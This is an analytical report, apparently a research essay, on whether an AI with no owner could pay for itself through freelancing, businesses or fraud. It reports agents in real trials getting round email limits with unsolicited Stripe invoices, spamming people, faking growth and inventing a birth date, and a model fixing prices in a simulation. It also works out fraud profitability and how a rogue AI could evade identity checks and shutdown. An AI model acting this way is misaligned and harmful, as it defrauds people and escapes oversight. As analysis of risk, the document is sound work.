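The platforms' rules make it difficult for an AI to use a company as cover, even though a company can own a bank account, sign contracts and outlive its founders. Fiverr accepts registered businesses but asks for a registration number and proof of address. For a business with employees, it also lists an ID check. HackerOne lets a business complete the tax form, but identity verification still requires a person with a physical document.

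The Wangs' companies existed only on paper, with no employees or operations, but investigators could trace the people who had registered them and opened their accounts. A developer might register a company and open accounts for an agent, then have no further involvement. The agent could perhaps use those accounts until somebody asked to check the founder's face again, which would happen within a year on HackerOne.

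The law would have to change before an AI could own such a company or even trade in its own name. Qu and colleagues note that legal systems do not treat AI software as an independent actor and usually hold its developers or operators liable. In 2025, for example, a federal judge in Florida allowed a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide to proceed against a chatbot's developers.

Qu and colleagues discuss giving self-sustaining agents a limited legal personality, similar to a corporation's. People could then sue an agent, courts could fine it, and the law could require it to carry insurance or deposit money to cover future harm. They worry that developers would use the agent to avoid blame. They prefer rules that let authorities freeze or seize an agent's funds while keeping the people who deploy it or profit from it liable.

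If platforms accepted that legal status, an AI could pass an identity check as itself, and much of its gray-market work could become honest. It would have to pay for insurance out of its earnings, which would be hard if it earned $10 a day. It would also have to be findable and have assets that a court could reach, so a rogue AI trying to avoid shutdown would have little reason to apply for the status.

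### Do the checks burden fraud as well?

A fraudster who wants dollars also needs an account that can receive them, faces the same requests for ID as an honest worker, and may have to pay a money mule for access. If the checks burdened work and fraud equally, they would reduce an AI's income without making fraud more attractive relative to work.

Identity and payment checks hinder an honest AI more than a dishonest one. An AI that won't lie can't get past a request for a passport, but one that will lie can, though it may have to pay a helper and lose some accounts. Identity checks therefore rule out the most honest way of earning money first.

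The difference between gray-market work and fraud is smaller. A fraudster has no reviews to lose when an account closes, and can also choose how the victim pays. The shop owner on Upwork will pay through Upwork, but a fraudster can look for victims willing to send cryptocurrency directly to a wallet, without going through a platform.

Complaints from fraud victims give banks and exchanges a reason to freeze an account, even if it passed every check. Gray-market income can move through the same accounts without anyone reporting it.

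A made-up example puts the two effects together. Say that a usable account costs $500 in helpers' fees, whatever the agent does with it. The freelancing agent described earlier withdraws $1,200 on average before it loses the account, which leaves $700 before running costs. A fraudulent agent uses the account once, for a $3,000 theft, and gets the money out with probability q:

**$3,000 × q − $500 > $700, so q > 0.4**

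Fraud earns more per account than freelancing if, in at least two of every five attempts, the agent can move the money before anyone freezes it. Fraud also needs each account for days rather than months, so it could earn more per month even at a lower success rate, as long as the agent could find new accounts and victims fast enough. Stronger checks at sign-up raise the $500 for both agents. Regular re-checks mainly hurt the freelancer, whose account has to last, and fast reporting by victims hurts only the fraudster.

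## What happened when AI agents were told to earn money?

Most agents told to earn money online have earned little or nothing. In a trial that began on November 30, 2026, three leading models ran 15 real businesses for 77 hours, and all 15 lost money. AI-run vending machines in offices have done better, but their customers were already in the building. In all these trials, people supplied the starting money and at least some of the accounts, so the agents had an easier start than an AI with no owner would.

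### A dollar from 50 submissions

In August 2026, someone in Poland gave an agent a server and a wallet and told it to pay for itself. We took our $10-a-day budget from the owner's funding proposal. The wallet started with 21.5 USDC, a dollar stablecoin, and held 22.61 after a month. The $1.11 the agent earned would have covered less than three hours of server time. The owner paid the server bill; otherwise the agent would have run out of money on the third day.

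The proposal describes the agent's income as roughly 125 times too low. Over a full month, the gap is more than twice that:

30 days × $10 ÷ $1.11 ≈ 270

A gap of 125 would fit about two weeks of costs, or a server at $4.60 a day. The author only estimated the server's cost, so the true gap could lie anywhere in that range. The income is more certain because anyone can look up the public wallet's balance.

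The agent seems to have done good work. It made 50 submissions to bounties, and nobody rejected any of them. Two took first place, one of them against 128 people. Bounties provided all of its income, about 2 cents per submission on average. The agent also offered 12 tools on Apify, a marketplace for programs that collect data from websites, and nobody used them.

The author then looked for buyers on the x402 payment network. On August 21, the network had 15,155 listings, and its volume over the previous 30 days was about $32,000. One seller of gift cards accounted for 68 percent of that volume. The median listing took in two cents a month, so the small agent would have needed about 15,000 listings earning that much, nearly as many as the whole network had. Ten days later, the number of listings had fallen to 14,441.

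Sales on x402 came to $32,000 a month, which would barely have paid for one eight-chip server even if a single agent had made them all. Excluding gift cards, sales were about $10,000 a month, enough to pay for 34 small agents if they had no other costs. OpenTask, another marketplace, had 290 agents offering their services but had never recorded a contract.

These counts come from one person, who presents them in a proposal requesting $8,000 to continue them and warns that a single agent can't show whether agents in general could support themselves. But the counts suggest that agents can't yet support themselves by selling to one another, and that they need customers whose money comes from somewhere else.

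### An app with 61 users

Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes a July 2026 trial in which GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, took over GutCheck, an iPhone app already in the App Store, with 61 users. For 24 hours the model had an unlocked computer, an email address, unlimited tokens, $250 in a bank account and $100 on a virtual card. Its instruction was "Grow this business as much as possible, now."

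It gained five users and no revenue, and its money fell from $350 to $250.50.

The lab reported a loss of $447 in its headline, but only $99.50 left the agent's accounts. The other $347.50 was most likely the cost of running the model, since the lab counted inference as a loss in its next trial. The agent processed 320.7 million tokens of input, so the cost would be about $1.08 per million, a believable price for a long task in which the model mostly rereads its own earlier work. At that rate, one day of work cost as much as the small agent can spend in five weeks.

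The agent soon found ways to improve the app's code but decided that finding users mattered more. Bot detection and the agent's difficulty using websites kept it from posting on Reddit and Product Hunt, and login errors kept it from buying ads on Apple and Meta. It emailed Jeffrey Roberts, who founded a support group for people with irritable bowel syndrome, to ask if it could promote the app on the group's forum. Roberts agreed. A test to confirm that visitors were human then blocked the agent, so it asked Roberts to post the message, and he did.

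It was less considerate toward the people who had signed up to test the app, and sent them large numbers of emails. As the deadline approached, it arranged a campaign on TestFi, a service that supplies app testers, to offer 50 of them an incentive to pay for GutCheck. Any sales would have looked like growth, but the agent would only have been getting its own money back. The campaign's price was $99.50, exactly the amount missing from the agent's accounts at the end.

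The agent also made ordinary business mistakes. It changed the app's price six times in the last 12 hours, starting with a discounted plan at $4.99 a year and ending at zero. It also lost three hours because it didn't notice that Chrome had used up the computer's memory. Some of the trouble was the lab's fault, because the bank's system for issuing virtual cards was broken and the lab had not tested it properly. A single day is also very little time to build an app's sales.

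### From emails to invoices

In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven models $300, a computer, a bank account and 72 hours. The models could take card payments through Stripe, and their instruction was "Make as much money as you can, starting now."

The seven agents made no money apart from $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself. They spent about $360 of their starting money, and running them cost another $2,800, for a total of around $450 per agent. Their paid ads appeared 76 times, and 11 real people visited their sites. Almost every agent chose to sleep for most of the trial, and one slept for more than 40 hours in a row.

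The most active agents caused the most trouble. Qwen 3.8 set up a service that checks the quality of public code, prepared free reports on several projects and emailed their owners. When it reached the limit on its email account, it paid for a second email service and sent 113 more messages before that service blocked it. Stripe emails every invoice to the customer, so the agent then used invoices to get around the limits. It sent 50 invoices, totaling $12,350 and ranging from $49 to $599, to people who had ordered nothing.

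According to its recorded reasoning, the model considered whether this was too aggressive and decided that an invoice was "a legitimate sales action." The lab stopped the agent and canceled the invoices after recipients complained. The income could have been honest if a recipient had read the invoice as an offer, paid it and received a thorough report, but anyone who paid because they thought they owed the money would have been a victim of fraud. The average invoice was for $247, so one payment would have paid to run the small agent for more than three weeks.

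Grok 4.5 sold a resume-rewriting service. It collected about 780 email addresses of job seekers from Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, and wrote to them repeatedly. One recipient complained publicly of getting about three emails a day. After Grok reached its own email limit, it also sent Stripe invoices totaling $81.

The agents in these trials turned to dishonest methods because honest ones had failed or somebody had blocked them, and in the GutCheck trial because time was running out. Qu and colleagues worry that an agent will drift toward illicit work because it pays better, but here the dishonest methods had not paid anything. An AI with no owner could face the same pressure whenever its server bill came due, with no one to cancel its invoices.

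### Shops with customers nearby

Agents have sold more when someone else has found the customers. In a 2025 experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in real businesses, had a Claude model named Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius chose the products and prices, and the customers were Anthropic's staff.

The shop lost money at first, mostly through poor judgment. Anthropic reports that someone offered Claudius $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online. Claudius didn't take the offer and said only that it would keep the request in mind. Unlike most shopkeepers, it also had to deal with many employees who enjoyed trying to make it misbehave.

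In the second phase, Claudius received new tools, such as customer-tracking software, and a second AI acted as its chief executive. The business added another machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. Anthropic reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared, which makes this the best result among the real trials. However, Anthropic kept changing the setup, so we can't tell how much any one change helped.

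An ownerless AI would struggle to copy this business because somebody has to allow the vending machine in the building and fill it. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven such machines in the offices of AI and related companies. When an agent asked for help with ordering or restocking, Andon Labs could provide it for a fee. Customers could request products from the agent in the office chat.

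*Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how that project led to AI-run stores and cafes within a year. In one San Francisco store, an agent called Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves (Axios, *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026).

An AI agent called Mona made poor purchases while running a cafe in Stockholm. According to Andon Labs' account, quoted in Willison (2026), it ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When staff objected, it suggested a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* reports that Google's Gemini lost $6,000 running the cafe before a GPT model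 took over. That loss would have paid for the small agent for 600 days.

### The same job in a simulation

Agents make much more money in simulated businesses. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs an imaginary vending machine for a year, and its score is the money it has at the end. The simulation includes dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. As of September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515 over five runs, or about $43 a day. Some of that was starting money, but it would still pay for several small agents.

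| Simulated vending machine | Money after one year | Same or related model in a real trial |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | GPT-6.2 Astra: five businesses, no sales |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | GPT-5.6 Sol: no revenue in 24 hours, and none in 72 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | Grok 4.5: no revenue in 72 hours except its own $5 |

The real trials lasted a few days, so we can't compare the amounts directly. But GPT-5.6 Sol's simulated balance averages $26 a day, while the model sold nothing in four days of real trials. The simulation supplies a machine, a place to put it and people who want snacks, so it mostly tests whether a model can manage a business that already has a market.

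Epoch AI cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the simulated year, four times what GPT-6 Astra made. That would still average only $173 a day, a sixth of the daily cost of an eight-chip server.

Some simulated profits also came from conduct that would be illegal in a real market. Distill Intelligence, a site that tracks AI news, reports that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels to fix prices in most of its runs on the vending-machine test. A model may behave differently if it suspects it is in a simulation, but a test in a real shop can't be repeated exactly because conditions change from week to week. According to ZenML, Andon Labs has tried to solve both problems by making simulated copies of its real businesses, so that it can repeat a situation many times.

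### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* gave Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon $1,000 for each business they started, and each model started five. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), the agents had a US bank account, a debit card, Stripe payments, web hosting, email, a browser and the ability to start helper agents.

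The rules banned unsolicited messages, the main method of Bottleneck Labs' agents. The businesses had to give refunds easily and deliver within 24 hours. They also had to sell something that customers couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $697.91 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

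Altogether the businesses lost $2,742, excluding computing costs. Astra came first because it spent the least. It bought only $65 of advertising per business and turned away paying customers because it interpreted the 24-hour rule too strictly. Andon Labs said Astra had calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable, but that this conclusion came more from pessimism than from data, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026).

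Doing nothing would have beaten all 15 businesses. But an ownerless AI must pay its bills even while idle. On the $10-a-day budget, 77 idle hours would cost $32.

Fable 5.2 came closer to finding a business that works. It took in $338 from two orders for same-day funeral programs, but that business lost $503. It took in another $316 from four reports that builders need for energy permits, and that business lost $134. Across its five businesses, Fable spent about $2.45 for every dollar it took in.

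All 12 sales in the trial came through Google ads. Only 1.7 percent of the clicks on Fable's ads led to a purchase, compared with about 4 percent for a typical business run by people. At 4 percent, and with the same average order, Fable's revenue would have been:

$697.91 × 4 ÷ 1.7 ≈ $1,642

That is $944 more, which would have cut the total loss of its five businesses from $1,013 to about $69, ignoring any cost of filling the extra orders. So Fable would have almost covered its advertising costs if its websites had turned visitors into buyers as often as human-run ones do. A longer trial might also have let it drop the three worst ideas and spend the money on the best one. But with five businesses per model and just over three days of trading before Christmas, a few orders could have changed the ranking.

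The agents were also more careful about the truth than those in Bottleneck Labs' trials, though not consistently. Fable refused to enter a false birth date on a form, and Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on behalf of a business. Neon twice made up a birth date and promised customers things it did not yet have. Neon was also the most independent of the three, completing tasks that the others passed to a human. Astra asked for human help 21 times in a trial that was supposed to involve none. Fable and Astra therefore lost some independence by being honest, as an ownerless AI would at an identity check.

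### Playbooks and other products

Several people have run longer trials on their own and published the results. Mark, in *I Ran a Company with 11 AI Agents for 30 Days*, reports that a team of Claude and Qwen agents completed 896 tasks, built eight products and published more than 190 social media posts. The team made nothing, against a target of 200 Australian dollars. Operation Talon, in *Day 10*, reports one sale of $29 after an agent listed 25 products and wrote more than 160 posts on X, where it had two followers. That averages $2.90 a day, less than a third of the small budget.

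The item Operation Talon's agent sold was a written guide, and another agent's whole business is selling one. Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* is the site of an AI called Tally, which has $100 and 60 days to earn $10,000 honestly. Its product is a $39 guide to running an agent like itself. A human set up its accounts and supplied a prepaid card, and Tally may not send spam, invent reviews or pretend to be human.

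Tally would have to sell 257 guides to reach its target. If 4 percent of visitors bought one, it would need about 107 visitors a day. On its second day, it had 24 visitors and no sales. Those figures are weak evidence about the following 58 days, when a single popular post could have changed the outcome. To cover $10 a day, it would need to sell only one guide every four days.

But Tally had already found another AI that had been selling similar kits for about 200 days and still reported no revenue. Like the sellers on x402, agents that sell advice on running agents have trouble because many of the people interested in the product are also trying to sell it.

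All these accounts are self-reported, and informing people wasn't the only reason to publish them. A dramatic failure attracts readers, and Tally's log advertises its guide. Someone whose agent makes $500 a month may prefer not to invite competitors. Published trials could therefore make agents look worse at earning money than they are, although the larger trials avoid this problem because they reported results for every agent.

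### Skill, access and demand

These failures had different causes, and better models would fix some of them more easily than others.

| Cause | Examples | Would a better model help? |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Turning down $100 for a $15 product; eggs without a stove; six price changes in 12 hours | Yes |
| Access | Bot detection, email limits, failed card payments, requests for human help | Partly |
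| Demand | Twelve tools with no users; 896 tasks with no income; the median x402 listing | Only if it finds something people want |

Skill has probably improved the most. Claudius went from regular losses to mostly profitable weeks, although it also had new tools. The Bottleneck Labs trials used models that newer ones have since surpassed. Fable 5.2 made 11 sales without spamming, while Bottleneck Labs' seven agents made none in about the same time. Fable 5.2 also had more than three times as much money per business, so a better model may not be the only reason.

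The trials understate how hard access would be for an AI with no owner. A company had opened GPT-5.6 Sol's bank account, and the model still could not pay by card. An AI with no owner would first have had to get an account. A more capable model may handle difficult websites better, but it will still lack a passport, and bot detection may also improve.

Demand is harder to judge from such short trials. Few human businesses make a profit in their first three days, and most of these agents had to invent a product and attract strangers to it. Freelancing and bug bounties start with a customer who has already decided to pay, which may be why bounties provided all $1.11 of the first agent's income. The hackbot that earned $53,000 also met existing demand, but it was supported by two experienced people and had an account in good standing. A fairer test of honest work would be to give an agent a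 verified freelance account, let it run for six months without intervention, and publish everything it earned and spent.

An agent that can't find customers could live on savings for a while, but copying itself would not help, because each copy would add expenses to be paid from the same savings. In *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, a simulated fleet with €10,000 and no income grew to 33 servers and ran out of money on day 153. With simulated income, the fleet kept between 40 and 80 servers running over 510 days, during which 268 new servers started and 190 shut down.

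## What does fraud bring in, and what does it cost to run?

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts $20.9 billion in reported losses from internet crime, including $17.7 billion from online fraud. The average fraud complaint was for about $39,000, enough to run the $10-a-day agent for more than ten years. But fraudsters don't keep all the money, because banks freeze some of it and money mules, launderers and staff take much of the rest. AI has made fraud cheaper and, in some tests, more persuasive, but people still did essential parts of the work in each study and case.

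### What victims report losing

In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a supplier, manager or other trusted contact, often from a hacked email account, and redirects a payment. Investment fraudsters use false information to persuade people to buy something. Victims reported losing $8.6 billion to investment fraud in 2025, including $7.2 billion to fake crypto investments. In impersonation scams, the caller or sender pretends to work for the government or a company's technical support. Romance scammers build a false relationship and then ask for money.

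| Type of fraud | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |
| Investment | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 |
| Technical or customer support | 47,794 | $2.13 billion | $44,700 |
| Romance and similar | 23,159 | $929 million | $40,100 |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | $798 million | $24,600 |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | $1,100 |

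The average for phishing is low partly because the FBI gives each complaint only one type, so a large theft that began with a phishing email may be listed under another type.

Large losses in a small share of cases also pull up the averages. People aged 60 and over filed 201,266 complaints with an average loss of $38,500, but only 6 percent of them lost more than $100,000. The typical victim probably lost much less than the average. A fraudster who planned around the average could run out of money while waiting for a big payment, as a bug hunter could while waiting to find a critical flaw.

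Many victims never report their losses. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) puts reported scam losses at $15.9 billion and cites estimates of more than $500 billion a year. One man in the article lost $800,000 of his retirement savings and was too ashamed to tell most of his family.

The FBI's total mainly covers losses reported by Americans. Complaints from more than 200 other countries account for less than $1.6 billion of it. *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (2026), submitted to a US Senate committee, estimates that scammers worldwide took $17 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. Chainalysis, the blockchain analysis company where Burns Koven works, had traced at least $14 billion of that and expected to find the rest later, as it had in earlier years.

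Cryptocurrency matters to an AI that has a wallet but no bank account. Complaints that mentioned cryptocurrency accounted for $11.4 billion, more than half of the losses in the FBI's report.

The FBI also counted 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, about 4 percent of the total. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of those losses and business email compromise for $30 million. The breakdown by type covers only about 13,500 of the complaints and $799 million of the losses.

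This count is a poor measure of how much AI contributes to fraud. It covers any complaint that refers to AI, so it could include a scam that merely promised profits from an AI trading program. It also misses victims who didn't know that AI had written the messages they received, and the FBI thinks there are many of them. Nor can a complaint show whether a person was directing the AI.

### What happens to the money

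In March 2025, an older person in Missouri who was buying a property received an email that seemed to come from the title company, and sent more than $1.3 million to the account named in the email. The FBI's recovery team asked the bank to freeze the account, which also held money from other victims. The account's owner was also a victim, an unwitting money mule whom fraudsters had told to send $1 million to an account in Hong Kong.

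A month later, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank already knew about the account and warned the city's bank, which recalled the payment. The fraudsters had deceived the city but lost the money because they had reused a mule.

In 2025, the recovery team pursued 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion and froze $679 million, or 58 percent. The frozen money was only about 3 percent of all losses reported to the FBI. The team handled fewer than one case for every hundred fraud complaints, and its average case involved nearly $300,000. Banks also stop some payments without the team's help, so victims recover more than 3 percent of losses overall, but these figures are not enough to calculate the exact share.

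Fraudsters still have to launder money that escapes a freeze before they can spend it safely. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports Chainalysis's estimate that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, including $16.1 billion through Chinese-language networks. Burns Koven describes an industry around these networks that sells scammers contact lists, social media profiles, fake investment sites and AI software. Some marketplaces hold the buyer's payment until the seller delivers, as a freelance platform does.

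Staff are another large cost. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) describes a romance-scam business in Myanmar with about 300 people. About 87 percent found victims and chatted with them, while the rest managed the business, took the victims' money, laundered it and ran the technology. Many chat workers in such businesses are victims of human trafficking whom the operators hold through debt and threats of violence.

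### From a $123,000 loss to a $29,000 profit

Suppose a group steals the average amount for a business email compromise. The first figure comes from FBI data, and every deduction is an assumption.

| Step | Assumption | Left for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's reported loss | FBI average | $123,000 |
| Banks freeze or recall part of it | 30% | $86,100 |
| Mules and launderers take a share | 40% of the rest | $51,660 |
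| Staff take a share | 25% of the rest | $38,745 |
| Supplies and failed attempts | $10,000 | $28,745 |

The operator keeps about 23 percent of what the victim lost. That would pay for the small agent for almost eight years, or for an eight-chip server for 28 days. To support a thousand copies, each with its own server, an AI would have to carry out about 13,200 such thefts a year. That is more than half the number of business email compromises victims reported to the FBI in 2025.

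The profit depends heavily on the size of the theft. If the victim lost $20,000 and the other assumptions stayed the same, the group would lose $3,700, because its share wouldn't cover the $10,000 spent on supplies and failed attempts. If banks stopped 58 percent of the money, which is the recovery team's success rate, the profit on the $123,000 theft would fall to about $13,200.

The 30 percent is an average over many thefts. In a single theft, the bank often catches nearly all of the money or none of it. In August 2025, for example, the FBI's team found that the entire $449,000 two home buyers had sent was still in the fraudsters' account.

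An AI that did all the staff's work would keep the $12,915 that goes to staff in the example, raising its profit by 45 percent to $41,660. It would still have to pay mules and launderers, and it might lose more to them than a human gang does, because it would be hiring strangers who could keep the money.

### Phishing emails written by AI

The best-known experiment on AI phishing had results that would encourage a fraudster. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) emailed 101 volunteers, recruited mainly around universities, and recorded who clicked on a link.

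| Who wrote the email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email (control) | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI alone | 54% |
| AI with a person checking | 56% |

The AI looked up each volunteer online and wrote a personal message. Its research was accurate and useful for 88 percent of them. The researchers needed about 34 minutes per person to do the same work by hand, while the AI cost about four cents per person.

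People still did a good deal of the work. The researchers spent an estimated 260 hours building the system and wrote its instructions. They also told it where each volunteer worked or studied, which made it easy to find the right person. The volunteers had signed up expecting targeted marketing emails, so they may have been more likely to click than strangers would be.

Heiding and colleagues also estimated what such emails might earn:

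**expected income per email = share who click × share of clicks that lead to a payment × amount paid**

They had no good data on how often a click leads to a theft, so they borrowed a figure from lawful online marketing, where a median of 2.35 percent of visitors buy something. For the amount, they used an industry estimate of $136. For the fully automated emails, this gives:

0.538 × 0.0235 × $136 = $1.72

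Each email costs about five cents, including a cent for the address it comes from. On those numbers, six emails a day would cover the small agent's costs.

A later experiment had much less profitable results. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Heiding and Lermen sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and only 12 people clicked, about one for every 22 emails. The researchers used shared templates rather than having an AI research each recipient, and they warn that receiving several emails within a few days may have made the volunteers cautious.

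With that click rate, the expected income drops to 14 cents per email. If only 0.6 percent of clicks, the lowest rate in the marketing data, led to a payment, the expected income would be less than four cents and each email would lose money. The formula can therefore give a large profit or a small loss, depending on numbers that nobody has measured for real fraud.

None of these sums includes the cost of getting a victim to pay after clicking, or of collecting the money afterward. Heiding and colleagues say their profit estimates are probably too high because they leave out the time needed to turn clicks into revenue. One of the people who clicked in the later study, an 85-year-old retired doctor, had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but the bank declined the payment.

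Newer studies have asked people to judge AI-written emails instead of counting clicks. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated AI-written emails 4.17 for realism on average, against 3.77 for real phishing emails, and generally found them less suspicious. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) describes earlier findings on AI phishing's persuasiveness as mixed, and notes that a cheap message can still fail if it doesn't fit the recipient's job or includes a detail that gives it away. Its participants only said whether they would open a link.

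### A week of friendly messages

Romance scams suit a language model because the scammer spends weeks exchanging text messages with the victim. To test whether an AI could win people's trust this way, Gressel and colleagues asked 22 volunteers to chat with two strangers for seven days. The volunteers thought both were human, but one was an AI agent. On the last day, each stranger asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

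About ten volunteers (46 percent) did what the AI asked, compared with about four (18 percent) for the human. The volunteers also trusted the AI more and sent it most of their messages, and one called talking to it "almost addictive."

The experiment was small, and ten other people dropped out before the end. The two partners recommended different apps for different reasons, which may explain part of the gap. The human partners were university employees with six hours of training, so they were probably less persuasive than experienced scammers. The volunteers had agreed to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas a real target can ignore the first message. Installing a free app is also a much smaller favor than sending someone $40,000.

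The researchers prepared most of what the AI needed. They built the software around it, invented its life story, planned each day's conversation and found the volunteers. But the AI held the conversations itself and recovered from mistakes such as forgetting a volunteer's name.

Interviews with scam workers suggest that criminals were not yet using AI to run whole scams. Gressel and colleagues spoke to 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. From late 2024 onward, they asked 34 of them about AI, and all 34 said they used ChatGPT in their daily work to translate, polish their writing or draft replies. Some businesses were testing whether AI could help one worker handle several victims at once, but nobody described an AI running a scam from beginning to end.

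The insiders gave two reasons for using people instead of a model. Experienced staff took over when it was time to ask for money, because a mistake at that point could waste weeks of work. Trafficked workers also cost less than a model, though this reason has probably weakened as models have become cheaper and better. An AI could also operate without a compound, which would save the expense of buildings and guards and leave police with no site to raid.

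But existing gangs could also use AI to save money, and they already have launderers, fake investment sites and people who know how to take the money.

### Do scams that buy AI tools earn more?

Burns Koven offers the only comparison here based on stolen money. Chainalysis looked for cryptocurrency payments from scams to Chinese sellers of AI tools, such as language models and face-swapping software, and compared scams with and without such payments.

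| | Visible payments to AI sellers | No visible payments |
|---|---|---|
| Average taken per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 |
| Median daily revenue | $4,838 | $518 |
| Average transfers received per day | 35.1 | 3.89 |

The median scam that bought AI took in enough each day, before paying anyone, to rent four eight-chip servers, compared with half a server for the median scam that didn't. Burns Koven concludes that AI lets scammers handle more victims at once and makes the larger scams more persuasive.

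The gap may mostly reflect which scams buy AI. A large, well-organized gang has more money to spend on tools of every kind. In the same testimony, scams that bought ready-made phishing kits took in 688 times as much as ordinary scams, and those that bought social media accounts in bulk took in 238 times as much. A batch of fake accounts is very unlikely to multiply a scammer's income by 238, so the buyers are probably professional gangs. Chainalysis also can't see AI that scammers get for free or pay for by card, so some of the scams with no recorded AI purchases must use it too.

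People ran all of these operations. The payments show that scammers bought AI tools, but not how much of the work the tools did.

Heiding and Lermen report that OpenAI says it has disrupted more than 40 malicious networks that used its models, and that Anthropic describes similar efforts. Here too, people were using the models, and not every network was committing fraud. The companies can report only what they detect, so an AI running on its own downloaded weights would not appear in their counts.

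### Will the model agree to do it?

To make money from fraud, an AI with no owner has to be willing to commit it as well as able to. Heiding and Lermen tested whether six leading models from 2025 would write scam messages aimed at older people. Claude and GPT-5 were the least willing, while each of the other four complied with at least one kind of request 70 percent of the time or more.

That test measured how models respond when a person asks for help with a scam. An ownerless AI would have to think of the scam itself or follow instructions that somebody left behind. A model that refuses to write a scam for a stranger might also refuse to support itself by scamming, but a test of single requests can't show that.

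Refusals work best when the request is obviously harmful, but a romance scam looks like friendly conversation until the scammer asks for money. Gressel and colleagues ran 250 invented romance-scam conversations through three safety filters from large AI companies, and none correctly identified any of them. The filters flagged some conversations, but only because they misclassified innocent messages as abuse.

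Safety training is a significant obstacle for an agent that rents a closed model, but it barely hinders one running an open-weight model whose refusals somebody has removed.

### Victims, banks and police

Fraud leaves victims who can report it. The FBI receives almost 3,000 complaints about internet crime a day, and each can include the account or wallet that received the money. Cryptocurrency also leaves a public trail. Burns Koven says that a single payment to a scam can lead investigators to hundreds of other victims' payments, and that many cryptocurrencies can be frozen. Stablecoins suit an agent that needs its savings to hold their value, but they are among the easiest to freeze because the company that issues them can block a wallet. If all of an AI's copies shared one wallet, a single complaint could lead to the loss of all the money in it.

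Investigators can also cut off a scam's income before the victims complain. In 2025, the FBI's Operation Level Up contacted 3,780 people who were losing money to crypto investment scams, and 78 percent of them did not know they were being scammed. The FBI estimates that its warnings saved them $226 million, or about $60,000 each. Agents stopped one victim from selling a house to invest $500,000.

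If most of the victims the FBI found didn't know they were being cheated, a scammer may have weeks or months to move the money before anyone reports the fraud.

The chance of punishment is also low. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that the authorities catch fewer than 0.05 percent of the people behind romance-baiting scams, which combine a false relationship with a fake investment. In 2025, joint operations by the FBI and Indian police led to about 175 arrests over call-center fraud. That year, the FBI received more than 80,000 complaints about the two main kinds of call-center scam, or more than 450 for every arrest, although not all of those calls came from India.

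When the police do act, they can shut down a profitable fraud operation. In December 2025, Indian police arrested six people and raided a call center near Delhi that had defrauded more than 600 Americans. Victims had reported losing $48.7 million to the network, enough to rent about 129 eight-chip servers for a year.

Criminal suppliers recover quickly. After US authorities cut one large marketplace off from the American financial system, it effectively shut down, but Burns Koven reports that its sellers moved to other platforms with little interruption. An AI could do the same if it had a copy on another server and savings in a wallet that nobody had frozen.

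Nobody can put an AI in prison, so the threat of arrest would deter an AI less than it deters a person. But the police can arrest the money mules and other helpers the AI depends on.
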